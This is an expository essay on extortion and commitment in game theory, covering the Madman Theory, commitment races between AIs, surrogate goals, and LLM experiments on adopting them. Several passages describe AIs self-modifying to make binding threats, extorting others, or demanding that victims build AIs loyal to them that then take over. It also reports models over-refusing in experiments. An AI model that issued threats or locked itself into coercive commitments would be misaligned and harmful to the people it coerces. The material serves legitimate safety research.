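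A bank robbery from December 1958 shows how low the critical risk can be. According to InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by Tim Harford, an old woman put a glass of liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying it was acid. She had nothing to gain by throwing it, but the teller gave her a bagful of money. When the police arrested her at another robbery, the glass contained tap water. Because the money belonged to the bank, even a slight doubt about the woman's sanity was enough to make the teller hand it over.

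Ellsberg used the idea to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis but failed against North Vietnam. The Soviets could remove their missiles without endangering their regime, and American support for President Kennedy made his ultimatum believable. North Vietnam's leaders had more at stake, so their critical risk was much higher, and the threats against them were less credible. The United States could do little to lower that critical risk or make its threats more credible.

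### Do leaders seen as mad get their way?

President Nixon hoped to overcome this problem by seeming unstable. He reportedly told an aide that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war", and called this the "Madman Theory". Schelling and Ellsberg had already argued that rationality can be a handicap in a conflict. Ellsberg later said he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries. He distinguished a leader who is unpredictable from one who is consistent but wants unusual things, such as someone who doesn't mind the losses a war would bring.

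McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, also distinguishes leaders who seem mad about one issue or when provoked from leaders who seem mad all the time. Her predictions depend on whether giving in would make the target any safer.

| How the leader seems mad | Example | Predicted effect on coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims on one issue | Hitler over the Sudetenland | Helpful |
| Irrational when provoked | Khrushchev over Berlin | Possibly helpful |
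| Extreme aims on everything | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful |
| Irrational at any time | Qaddafi against Reagan | Harmful |

In September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on Hitler, whom he called "half mad". But after meeting him, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British leaders gave up the Sudetenland partly because they hoped that Hitler's extreme aims went no further than uniting Germans. Someone who expects endless demands, or an attack whatever he does, has less reason to give in. McManus chose four prominent cases to see whether her theory was plausible, so they can't show how often it holds.

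In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus also tested the effect of a reputation for madness on a larger scale, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations. A correction to the article (McManus, 2020) gives results from 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of leaders. Countries were more likely to start military disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness. In 759 disputes, targets were also more likely to respond with force if the leader who started the dispute had such a reputation.

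A slight reputation for madness made targets less likely to fight back when the leader's country held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. This result comes from a corrected analysis, because an error in the original data had distorted the comparison. McManus suggests that people resist a mad leader with a strong army because they fear what he will do next.

The finding that others challenge leaders with strong reputations for madness held up in almost all of McManus's alternative analyses, but 12 of the 20 most influential observations in that part of the study involve Saddam Hussein. The finding about fighting back is weaker, and disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years. Data like these also can't fully separate the effect of seeming mad from the effect of whatever the leader did to earn the reputation.

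Other research suggests that displaying emotion can help in a single negotiation. McManus cites psychological experiments in which anger and volatility won concessions, and a study of the Berlin crisis in which anger had more effect when it came from normally calm leaders. But Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a leader is acting. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion piece, considers both explanations for President Trump's conduct toward Iran.

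A strategic threatener posing as an accidental one has a similar problem. It has to look broken while still reliably punishing those who refuse and sparing those who pay. A habit distorted by chance would probably be less consistent and sometimes punish people who had paid. A target could reasonably be suspicious if a supposed accident produced exactly the rule an extortionist would choose.

### Mistaking an accident for a scheme

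Too much suspicion also harms the target. If it mistakes the real warehouse guard for a scheme and refuses, it loses 10 units instead of 4, and its refusal deters nobody. If it also retaliates, it loses even more.

When accidents are rare, rejecting a real one usually does less harm than mistaking a scheme for an accident. Suppose the test is strict enough to deter schemers but rejects half of all real accidents. With the numbers used in the table of policies, the target loses 0.07 per encounter, less than it would lose by always refusing or always paying. But if the target lost 100 units when punished instead of 10, it would lose 0.52 per encounter with the same test and still only 0.24 by always paying. Targets facing catastrophic harm therefore need a test that both catches schemes and seldom rejects real accidents.

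Schemers also make real accidents harder to believe. Suppose nine in ten accidents and half of all schemes pass the test, and the test hasn't deterred schemers. Then only about 26% of the threats that pass are real accidents. The owner of a faulty system might publish its records to prove its origin, but once some owners can do this, those who don't will look guilty. Miller and colleagues describe the same effect with a spell that forces people to tell the truth. If anyone could cast it on himself before a trial, jurors would distrust a defendant who didn't. An owner who really had lost the records would be distrusted too.

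Secrecy can make a move look more sinister too. During the Cuban missile crisis, Ellsberg writes, Soviet concealment and lying supported the most ominous interpretations of what the missiles were for. Sometimes people blame the wrong country, as when a Ukrainian missile hit Poland in 2022 and early reports attributed it to Russia. Introducing an interview with Ellsberg in *Risking Nuclear War to Avoid Humiliation*, Jay calls this one of the most dangerous moments since the Russian invasion. Retaliating against Russia would have punished a country that hadn't fired the missile and risked a war between nuclear powers.

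## What happens when both sides try to commit first?

A target's policy of refusing and a threatener's policy of punishing each work best if the other side learns of them before settling on its own policy. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought the matter through.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a race between agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice produced their options. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. Among these agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In the game of chicken, a driver wins by throwing her steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is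 watching. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either has looked, they crash.

Agents that only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict too. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are formal rules for a fair split. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later the AIs meet, and the small difference between their rules locks them into a war. A LessWrong reader said he had seen groups of people fall out similarly because they had vowed to retaliate on slightly different principles.

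Costly fights of this kind are fairly rare among people, but people are also bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She couldn't have gone through with it, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code to make such a threat binding. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, though by 2020 he thought they were one of the most important things to think about.

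### What "first" means

Agents learn about each other gradually while they make their own choices. In Kokotajlo's sense, a commitment comes first if the other agent has already taken it into account when choosing, even if the commitment happens later in time. Suppose a target fixes its policy in 2028, and a company will release a threatener in 2030. If the target works out in 2028 what the threatener will do and adapts to it, the threatener has moved first, although nobody has built it yet.

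Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* presents a model of Yudkowsky's in which moving first requires the other side to adapt. A Baron can reveal his affair with a Countess, which would leave each of them 100 units worse off, and he wants 10 units for keeping quiet. He compares four rules, including always keeping quiet and revealing the affair only if she doesn't pay. For each rule, he assumes that she will take it as fixed and do whatever is then best for her. She pays only under the second of these rules, so he adopts it. The Countess could reason the same way about him, but they can't both be right, because each would be assuming that the other adapts.

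One of Armstrong's readers wrote that whoever commits first wins. Another objected that there is no "first", since an agent's source code already determines what it will do. This objection removes timing from the problem, but it doesn't settle which agent adapts to the other.

A target that reads a threatener's code before choosing its own policy lets the threatener commit first. It could avoid this by not reading the code. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that in a game of chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to avoid seeing that the other has removed their steering wheel, and that if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains anything by removing the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, and that two drivers who misjudge each other can still crash.

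Avoiding learning what the other side will do may also be harder than it sounds. Martín Soto, who has studied updateless agents, points out that just thinking about the other side's incentives can reveal what it is likely to do. An agent worried about this may commit at once to avoid learning something that would weaken its resolve.

### Two stable outcomes

In the worked example, suppose the target chooses between paying and refusing, and the threatener chooses between threatening everyone and only targets that would pay. The threatener can tell which targets would pay and always punishes a refusal. The table gives the target's payoff first.

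| | Threatener threatens everyone | Threatener threatens only payers |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | −4, +4 | −4, +4 |
| Target refuses | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In the first, the target refuses and the threatener threatens only payers. The target would lose 4 units by switching to paying, and the threatener would lose 1 by threatening everyone. In the second, the target pays and the threatener threatens everyone. The target would lose 6 more units by refusing, and the threatener would gain nothing by threatening only payers. The target prefers the first equilibrium and the threatener prefers the second. If each acts as it would in the equilibrium it prefers, the target refuses, the threatener punishes it, and they lose 11 units between them.

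Game theorists have a standard argument for expecting targets to refuse. Threatening everyone is weakly dominated by threatening only payers, because the two policies earn the same from a payer but threatening everyone loses 1 unit on a refuser. A threatener with the slightest doubt about whether the target will pay should therefore threaten only payers, and a target that expects this should refuse.

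But the argument holds the target's policy fixed, as Carl would. If the target instead reads the threatener's policy before choosing its own, it will pay a threatener that threatens everyone and refuse one that threatens only payers. The threatener therefore gets 4 units from threatening everyone, which is the dominated policy, and nothing from threatening only payers.

The argument also assumes that a threatener can recognize refusers without lowering its own payoff. If checking a target's policy lowers that payoff by 0.1 units, the threatener earns more by threatening everyone than by checking whenever fewer than one target in ten refuses. Where all targets already give in, a threatener loses nothing by threatening everyone, so it won't learn from experience to be selective.

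Each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to adapt. A threatener that binds itself to threaten everyone gains 4 units from a target that looks first and gives in, and loses 1 on a target already bound to refuse. Binding itself is therefore worthwhile if it expects more than 20% of targets to look first. A target that binds itself to refuse loses nothing to a threatener that looks first, and 10 units to one that is already bound. Paying would lose the target 4 units, so binding itself to refuse is worthwhile if it expects more than 60% of threateners to look first.

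Suppose the threatener thinks that 30% of targets look first, and the target thinks that 70% of threateners do. Both bind themselves and lose. Neither has miscalculated, and both estimates may be correct. This target happens to be one of the 70% of targets that don't look first, and this threatener is one of the 30% of threateners that don't.

### How the weaker reasoner can win

Being good at prediction can be a handicap in such a race. Suppose two players each write down how many whole dollars they want out of 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both get what they wrote, and otherwise they get nothing. One player predicts the other perfectly and always makes the best reply. The other can't predict anyone but knows this about his opponent, so he writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

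The weaker player doesn't need to think. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces him with a rock that has $9 painted on it. The rock's opponent follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. The LDT agent takes $1 and the rock gets $9, whereas two LDT agents playing each other could expect at most $5 each. This doesn't mean anyone should try to become a rock, because the LDT agent in this example leaves $9 only for a natural rock. It gives nothing to a person who turns himself into a $9 rock, or to a robot that someone built to demand $9.

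Some readers denied that the rock wins anything, since it has no use for money. If somebody painted the number to collect $9, they said, the real opponent is the painter. Another reply was that the agent could give in at random, slightly less than five times in nine, which would keep the rock's average below $5. That makes sense if a painter is watching, but against a natural rock it lowers the agent's average from $1 to about 56 cents without deterring anyone.

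### Are only foolish agents caught?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races affect only agents who act like idiots when they meet an opponent that seems committed. Under his rule for the ultimatum game, someone who makes an unfair demand gets less on average than they would from an even split, no matter how early they committed to it, so there is no reason to race. He is especially suspicious of any analysis in which the weaker reasoner wins. He was once just as suspicious of the claim that two perfectly rational agents must defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and looking for an alternative led him to a forerunner of FDT.

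Kokotajlo agreed that agents who reason like this would probably cope well, but he wasn't confident that people will build such agents. When asked what rationality is, experts usually offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory. An AI might pick up one of these early in its development, and already be in a race to commit first by the time it could modify itself to reason better.

Wei Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem off and on since 2009 without getting far, and others seemed to be stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

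Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, questions whether the other side will adapt. A policy of rejecting unfair demands changes an opponent's behavior only if the opponent chooses its policy in response. But the agent that rejects unfair demands refuses to adapt to its opponent's policy, to avoid being exploited. A threatener can likewise ignore its targets' commitments, because backing down whenever it meets a committed refuser would lead targets to commit to refusing. A threatener that punishes a known refuser loses 1 unit and gains nothing, but it may be carrying out a commitment that was a good bet when it made it.

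Soto added that an opponent could target the responder's idea of fairness. If the responder thinks $5 is fair, the opponent could check for this and punish the responder according to how far $5 is from the opponent's own idea of a fair share. A responder that adapted to the punishment would change its mind about what is fair. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't play in a way that rewards whoever is one step more sophisticated. He said he would insist on $9 himself against someone who tried this, and that the other person would find no way around it. Soto replied that the person insisting on $9 would then lose money too.

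UDT removes the need to rush but doesn't rule out conflict. An updateless agent can think for as long as it likes and then do what it would have wanted to commit to at the start. DiGiovanni accepts that this prevents careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked a reasonable way of splitting the gains. But if two updateless agents each ignore what they know about the other's demand to avoid weakening their own position, they are playing chicken without seeing each other's move. Each will dare if its starting beliefs make it likely enough that the other will swerve. The estimates of 30% and 70% could be two such starting beliefs, since agents that follow the same decision theory can still have different beliefs and model the problem differently.

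The decision theorist Abram Demski sees this as a limit of UDT itself. A single updateless agent can coordinate with the versions of itself that might have made different observations, because they all share the same starting beliefs. Two separate agents don't share starting beliefs, and each wants to set its policy before the other does, so they compete to decide while knowing as little as possible.

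Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compares the problem to Go. A player who improves enough will beat any human, but improving doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of oneself. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, and also better ways to get a little more than their share.

DiGiovanni and Soto seem right that an agent can be caught in a race to commit first without being foolish. That doesn't show such races will be common, and DiGiovanni expects capable agents mostly to avoid disastrous conflict. How often they happen depends on whether threateners and targets are in symmetrical positions.

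### What might favor the target

One difference is that agents who refuse threats and make none lose nothing when they meet each other, even if each takes a turn as threatener and as target. When two agents that refuse all threats but also threaten everyone meet in both roles, each loses 11 units, 10 as a target and 1 as a threatener. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about bargaining: more kinds of agents accept fair demands than unfair ones, so aggressive demands are riskier. This advantage is probably the strongest reason to expect refusal to win. It is weaker where threateners seldom meet other threateners, as with the hosts that learned to extort their microbes, and it doesn't help agents who disagree about what is fair.

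The size of the threatener's own loss matters too. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail has so much to lose that she would commit only if she were almost certain of being paid. But in the worked example, the threatener needs only a 20% chance that the target will give in to make committing worthwhile, while the target needs a 60% chance that the threatener will back down, which gives the threatener the advantage. DiGiovanni thinks only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would take such a gamble, but he can't rule out that some AIs would be like that.

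Kokotajlo also expects most agents to start out with some resistance to exploitation, from evolution, culture or training. If most victims resist, bullies waste resources on fights, and others may join forces against them. Wei Dai thought this too optimistic, because people often give in to threats, governments negotiate with terrorists, and an AI that learns from people may do no better. Kokotajlo replied that most governments manage to suppress kidnapping even though most families would pay.

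The example is less reassuring than it seems because it relies on police who are stronger than the kidnappers. Wei Dai also argued that future exploitation could be far worse than what people suffer now. Exploiters today have to keep their victims alive, working, and not so unhappy that they rebel. An advanced AI could instead demand that its victims build another AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

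It is hard to say whether selection would favor agents that commit early or agents that wait and adapt. Soto compares an agent that commits on an early guess to a gambler who stakes everything on one bet. More cautious gamblers tend to last longer, and so might agents that wait and adapt. But agents that always adapt may lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them.

### Chosen policies that no longer respond

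A commitment race can produce a threatener that chose its policy to influence targets but is then as unresponsive to them as the warehouse guard. Suppose a threatener guesses, after very little thought, that 30% of targets will give in, and irreversibly commits to threatening everyone. When it later meets a known refuser, it makes the threat and carries it out, even if it can see by then that it will gain nothing.

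A target that pays when threats are accidental and refuses when they are strategic would get this case wrong. It would see a clear motive in the threatener's records, refuse, and lose 10 units instead of 4. Such threateners can also change whether always paying or always refusing is better. Suppose again that each encounter has a 0.01 chance of an unresponsive accidental threat and a 0.05 chance of a strategic one. Always refusing is better if all the strategic threateners respond to the target's policy, but always paying is better if more than 28% of them have bound themselves in this way. At 80%, always paying loses an average of 0.24 units per encounter, and always refusing loses 0.50.

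Refusal might still have prevented the commitment. If the threatener based its guess on how targets generally behave, and more of them had refused, it might have guessed below 20% and never committed. One target's refusal would hardly affect the guess, but refusals by many targets that reason alike could. If the threatener invented the number without considering real targets, the targets' policies could not have made a difference.

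### Reconsidering an early commitment

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, studies this using a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly. Alice loses 10 units in a crash, 1 unit if she swerves while the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares while he swerves. She decides to always dare, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees him dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy, meaning that he dares whatever her policy is.

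A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had it known they were possible, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice is open-minded and puts this probability at *p*, she expects to lose 10*p* by daring and 1 by swerving, so she swerves if *p* is above one in ten. The predictor's daring has made her aware that he might be crazy, but she doesn't count it as evidence that he is.

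A normal predictor can foresee this, so he dares in order to put the idea into Alice's head, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues find that, in general, an agent can't reconsider in a way that both follows the best policy by its revised beliefs and is safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a more stubborn version of Alice who ignores a new possibility whenever taking it seriously would let someone exploit her. She is safe from normal predictors but crashes into every crazy one. They prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit.

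The same could happen to a target that had decided to refuse before it had ever heard of accidental threats. When it met something like the warehouse guard, it would have to estimate what share of the threats a payer faces it should have expected to face even if it refused. If that share was more than 40%, it would start paying. A strategic threatener would therefore want targets to hear about faulty warehouse guards.

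An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. That would bring back the pressure to commit early.

### Delaying commitments

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent might instead avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. The agent can do this without anyone else's cooperation, but it has to realize that these thoughts are dangerous before it has them.

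Under a scheme called the Boomerang protocol, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its owner can withdraw it until then. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. Each agent submits its final decision in encrypted form before the period ends and reveals it afterwards. Only the agent that committed later may make its decision depend on what the other agent decides.

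In the protocol's example, Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into a game of chicken. Bob throws out his a second later, before noticing that she has done so. Both wheels come back after a minute, like boomerangs. Bob submits a decision to catch his if Alice doesn't catch hers. Alice lets hers go, so Bob catches his and swerves. Another rule lets them look for an outcome that is better for both before Bob swerves. Swerving would cost Bob 20 units and gain Alice 10. If they both stop instead, and Bob pays Alice 1 unit and declares her the braver driver, he loses only 1 and she gains 11.

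The protocol's author thinks the hardest part would be persuading everyone to use it, because it fails if agents can make binding commitments elsewhere. Agents might also cheat by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable third party to submit it for them. The protocol can prevent a crash, but it doesn't protect targets. In the worked example, a threatener that published its commitment first would still collect 4 units from a target that published second. The guard would be unaffected because it commits to nothing and reads no records.

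*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents have no real need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side, so it has time to choose a moderate demand. If both sides do this, their demands may overlap slightly, and the essay proposes a rule to keep the damage small. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so 6% of the pie is lost. Larger overlaps do much more damage. If each agent demanded 60%, the same rule would leave them with 20% each.

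A reader offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes: refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If most rocks were former unfair bargainers hiding their origins, other agents would come to suspect all rocks and refuse them.

In a reply to this reader a few days after publishing the essay, the author described a possibly fatal flaw in its argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that had turned itself into a rock before learning of the exception. This would help the agent against such rocks without encouraging anyone to become one, since opponents who knew about the exception couldn't benefit from it. But if agents add this exception, turning into a rock benefits those who don't know about it, so the agents that commit earliest and know least would again have the advantage.

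The author thought the reader's explanation might be right instead, but only if the simpler agent's decision to become a rock somehow depended on the other agent's refusal. The simpler agent couldn't simulate a more complex opponent, though it might be able to imagine some of the simple rules that opponent uses. By then, the author claimed only that the scheme would stop a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster. DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AIs, and make sure beforehand that they have safeguards, such as safe Pareto improvements, for when their commitments conflict.

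## Can the harm be limited without knowing the origin?

A target that can't tell how a threat arose may still be able to reduce the harm from refusing it. One way is to give the target's agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that threateners can threaten instead of something people care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

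### Moving the threat to something harmless

Suppose the target in the worked example is a company that uses an AI agent to negotiate. The company trains the agent to treat the threatener burning 1 unit of its own money as exactly as bad as the real punishment, which would cost the company 10 units. The threatener can now demand 4 units and threaten to burn 1 unit if the agent refuses. Carrying out either threat costs the threatener 1 unit, and the agent is equally likely to pay whichever threat it faces. The table gives the company's payoff first.

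| | Ordinary threat | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | −4, +4 | −4, +4 |
| Agent refuses | −10, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Average if the agent pays half the time | −7, +1.5 | −2, +1.5 |

The company saves 5 units per threat on average, and the threatener earns the same as before. The saving comes entirely from refused threats, so a surrogate goal doesn't help a company whose agent always pays.

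So far, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The agent could provide one by treating the burning of 0.9 units like a punishment that costs the threatener 1 unit. The threatener would then average 1.55 units instead of 1.5. DiGiovanni adds that such a discount can compensate threateners for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about the money.

In the original example, from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice is afraid of death threats, so she makes herself dread the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, so her new fear wouldn't affect the rest of her life. But someone who wanted more leverage might threaten to make the sphere and kill her as well. Baumann suggests that she should dread larger spheres more, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger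 one instead.

Once Alice fears spheres, she may want to get rid of the fear because it attracts threats, or protect herself from those threats by adopting another surrogate goal. Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought it failed for this reason. Baumann thinks Alice could also make herself care about keeping her new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't have to change its goals, since it could adopt a policy of responding to sphere threats as it does to death threats.

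### Improvements that are safe for both sides

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. To recognize one, people usually need to know what would have happened otherwise, and the two sides in a dispute often disagree about that. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that is certain to give every player at least as much as they would have got without it.

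In their example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Going without an army is always worse, so both send one. If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The governments can't predict what their commissions will choose.

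The governments can agree to tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash without armies actually leaves each country with 1. The argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are always worse, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Nobody has to predict who will back down or decide who should get the desert.

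A surrogate goal likewise doesn't require the company and the threatener to agree on what payment would be fair, or on whether the threatener is a schemer or the product of bad training, because the agent pays as often as it would have without the surrogate goal.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is a simulated conflict. Both sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and accept the result. Suppose they are fighting over territory worth 10 units, one side has a 70% chance of winning, and each side would lose 3 units by fighting. A real war would give them averages of 4 and 0, while a simulated one would give them 7 and 3. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions a version that replaces the war with a lottery at the same odds. DiGiovanni's research agenda lists single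 combat as a historical precedent.

These schemes need credible commitments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out that proving a representative has a different goal takes a lot of transparency, which may be impossible when people make the decisions in their heads. They study promises that others can check afterwards. The players first promise what they will really do after each combination of written moves, then write their moves on paper.

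In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments between the players. In their version of chicken, a crash gives each player −9. Under the agreement, if both players write "dare", a random draw decides whether they crash or both swerve, and each averages −2. No other outcome is worse for either player than before. Each player's new payoff is 2.5 plus half the old one, so the agreement gives them no reason to play differently.

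By the same reasoning, paper moves and payments can't help in the worked example. The two sides' payoffs total 0, the most they can get, both when there is no threat and when the target pays. A change that makes neither side worse off must therefore leave the payoffs in both cases unchanged. To preserve the strategic structure, it must also change each side's payoffs by a straight-line rule, like the one in chicken. But a straight-line rule that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the target's −10. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the agent still acts as if refusing were worth −10, while the company actually gets 0.

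### Will the threatener use the substitute?

A strategic threatener that believes the agent cares about the harmless threat can switch to it. If the threatener suspects a trick, it will threaten the real harm instead, and the agent will respond as it always has. Baumann therefore thinks a surrogate goal that nobody believes in leaves the target no worse off. Alice should announce her plan before she carries it out, because once she fears spheres she will want to hide that fear. Developers could build the surrogate goal into an AI system from the start, and a threatener might verify it by running a simulation.

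Choosing a substitute that suits every threatener is harder. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two main obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation. In the worked example, a threatener that loses only 0.5 units by punishing won't switch to burning 1 unit. If the agent accepted the burning of 0.5 units as the substitute instead, threatening it would become more attractive to everyone. An ordinary threatener would need only a one in nine chance of being paid, down from one in five.

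Baumann would like a surrogate goal to leave threats as attractive as they were before. Making them more attractive helps extortionists gain resources, while making them less attractive may lead threateners to punish anyone who adopts a surrogate goal, and they would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about.

An accidental threatener may not switch to a harmless act. The warehouse guard habitually strikes at anyone who withholds payment, and burning money isn't part of that habit. An angry animal that enjoys revenge would get no satisfaction from destroying its own food. Some threateners may want to cause the harm for its own sake, and no harmless act would satisfy them. In all these cases, the company still loses 10 units if it refuses.

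But the surrogate goal doesn't make these cases worse, as long as the agent responds to real threats as before. A company could give strategic threateners more reason to threaten the substitute by making its agent less likely to give in to real threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) warn in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that this could make the agent behave worse when a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. The guard would ignore the surrogate goal, so if the agent gave in less often, the company would suffer the real punishment more often.

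A threatener that is still learning might adopt the substitute without understanding it. If burning 0.9 units works as well as a punishment that costs 1 unit, threateners that burn money lose 0.1 units less whenever a target refuses. Natural selection could favor them, but only slowly, and only after some threatener had tried burning money.

Surrogate goals help most when a target refuses and strategic threateners threaten it anyway. In the earlier example, 80% of strategic threateners have bound themselves to threaten everyone, and a company that always refuses loses 0.50 units per encounter. If the bound threateners can still choose what to threaten and switch to threatening to burn money, the company's loss falls to 0.10, all of it from accidents. If they bound themselves to the real punishment before they heard about surrogate goals, its loss stays at 0.50.

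### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published experiments on whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumors about his restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The model decides whether David should give in. The researchers wanted it to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the first.

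The models' default behavior made this hard to test. In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and a model that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. Models also often gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models sometimes did so as often as they gave in to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones, which made their responses more varied. The default rates in the experiments partly reflect these instructions, so they don't show how often the models would give in without them.

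The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate queries to check whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and decide how to respond. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

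Separate queries matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In the third query, the model sees only the translated threat.

| Method | How closely responses to the two threats matched | Change in decisions about burning money without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much less closely than with the other methods | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
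| Fine-tuning | Most closely | About 9 points |
| Three queries, with or without a fine-tuned translator | Almost as closely as with fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column gives rough changes in percentage points across 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire. An agent that made a special effort to prevent such losses would be pursuing the surrogate goal where it wasn't wanted. Using three queries caused the fewest side effects, because the model responds as usual to anything that isn't a threat to burn money. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 was unaffected.

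The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old by late 2026. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-query method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may do better, but they may also more readily detect that a threat to burn money harms nobody.

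These experiments test only the target's behavior. Each scenario specifies the threat in advance, so the results don't show whether a threatener would choose to burn money instead, or would earn as much by doing so. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also note that the right response is less obvious when a target can do more than pay or refuse, such as run advertisements to counter a smear campaign.

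### Cheaper conflict invites harder bargaining

If refusing becomes less harmful, the company may want its agent to refuse more often. When 80% of strategic threateners have bound themselves, a working surrogate goal changes the better policy from always paying to always refusing. If the company made that switch, the threateners would lose their income, and they could respond by ignoring the surrogate goal and threatening the real harm again.

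Threateners face a similar temptation. If both sides agree to simulate the punishment, a threatener no longer loses 1 unit when its target refuses, so it can profit by threatening anyone who has even the slightest chance of paying.

DiGiovanni's agenda describes a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. For the company, this means paying as often as it would if the threatener insisted on threatening the real harm. Taking part then doesn't weaken the threatener's bargaining position.

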